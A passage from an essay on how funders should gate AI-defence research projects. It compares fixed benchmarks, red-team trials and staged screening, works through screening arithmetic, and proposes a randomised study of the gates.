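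DARPA said the bounty had proved the value of the designs. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* notes that the agency was "calling it a win" even though some attacks had worked. That may be fair, but the announcement gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether DARPA would also have called 20 vulnerabilities a win.

DARPA reported in its announcement that the teams patched four of the weaknesses during the bounty, but gave the number as three on the bounty's website. It expected the teams to fix the rest in the programme's final phase or outside the funded work. The findings therefore influenced what the teams did next, but neither account mentions any team gaining or losing funding. DARPA also paid for more frequent measurement. Galois, which built the bounty's platform, led a separate project to develop security metrics that would guide design decisions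 along the way.

### Screening in stages

The obvious compromise is to use all the methods, starting with the cheapest, as the invented contract does, so that people attack only the few defences that pass the cheaper tests.

The savings can be large. Suppose 100 projects apply for further funding and ten are sound. Each stage passes 90% of sound projects and 30% of weak ones, and results at different stages are independent. If all 100 projects go straight to the experts, nine sound projects and 27 weak ones pass, at a cost of $20 million. With all three stages, about 16 projects reach the experts, the expert tests cost $3.2 million, and about seven sound projects and two weak ones pass.

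The saving would be smaller if the defences that fool the fixed suite also tend to fool the automated attackers, which seems likely.

The staged gate also rejects nearly three of the ten sound projects, rather than one, because a project has to pass every stage. Sound but unconventional defences may do much worse. If the fixed suite passes only 40% of them, 32% of them get through all three stages.

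The other objection is that teams will work toward passing the screen rather than the expert test. They have to pass the screen first and can work on it every day, while the expert test is distant and uncertain. The 2018 warm-up is an extreme example of this.

A loose threshold helps with both problems, because a team that passes comfortably gains nothing by improving its score. Some sound ideas will still fail, so teams should have a way around the screen. The funder could let a team explain why the suite is a poor test of its idea, then pay one expert for 20 hours to check. The self-funded prize from the 2018 contest is another option, though it favours teams with money. For an early idea, it seems better to use the suite for feedback, without a pass mark. A screen makes more sense for a mature defence that is said to stop common attacks, much as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a floor for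 released models.

### The comparison that would settle it

To learn which gate guides research better, a funder would have to assign gates to projects at random. Some teams would work towards a score on a fixed benchmark, others towards surviving a red team, and perhaps a third group towards a staged gate. The teams would need to know their gate from the start, because the experiment is meant to test how the gate affects their choices.

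After two years, new attackers would test every project's defence under the same budget and the same limit on over-refusal. The comparison should include projects the gates had ended, because otherwise a gate that stopped every project except one lucky success would look excellent. The attackers shouldn't know which group a defence came from. Ziegler and colleagues similarly assigned each contractor a random filter each day without saying which one.

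A study that randomly assigned projects to the two gates would be expensive. If 20% of projects under one gate produced a robust defence and 40% under the other did, the study would need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $2 million a project, that would cost $320 million for one year. Shorter projects would cost less. A programme with eight-week sprints, like ARIA's, could randomly assign a gate for each sprint, though that would show little about how teams choose long-term ideas.

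The four precedents can't substitute for such a study. HACMS used survival trials and did well, but its researchers started with a verified kernel and compiler, and no similar group worked towards a fixed score. The bounty tested existing designs, Redwood ran one project, and the 2018 contest apparently never reached its main stage.

A funder that already uses a staged gate can answer part of the question much more cheaply by sending the experts a few projects that failed the screen. Suppose 40 projects fail and the funder picks ten of them at random. If none survives, the share of rejected projects that would have survived is probably below 26%. If three survive, the screen is rejecting good work and needs to change.
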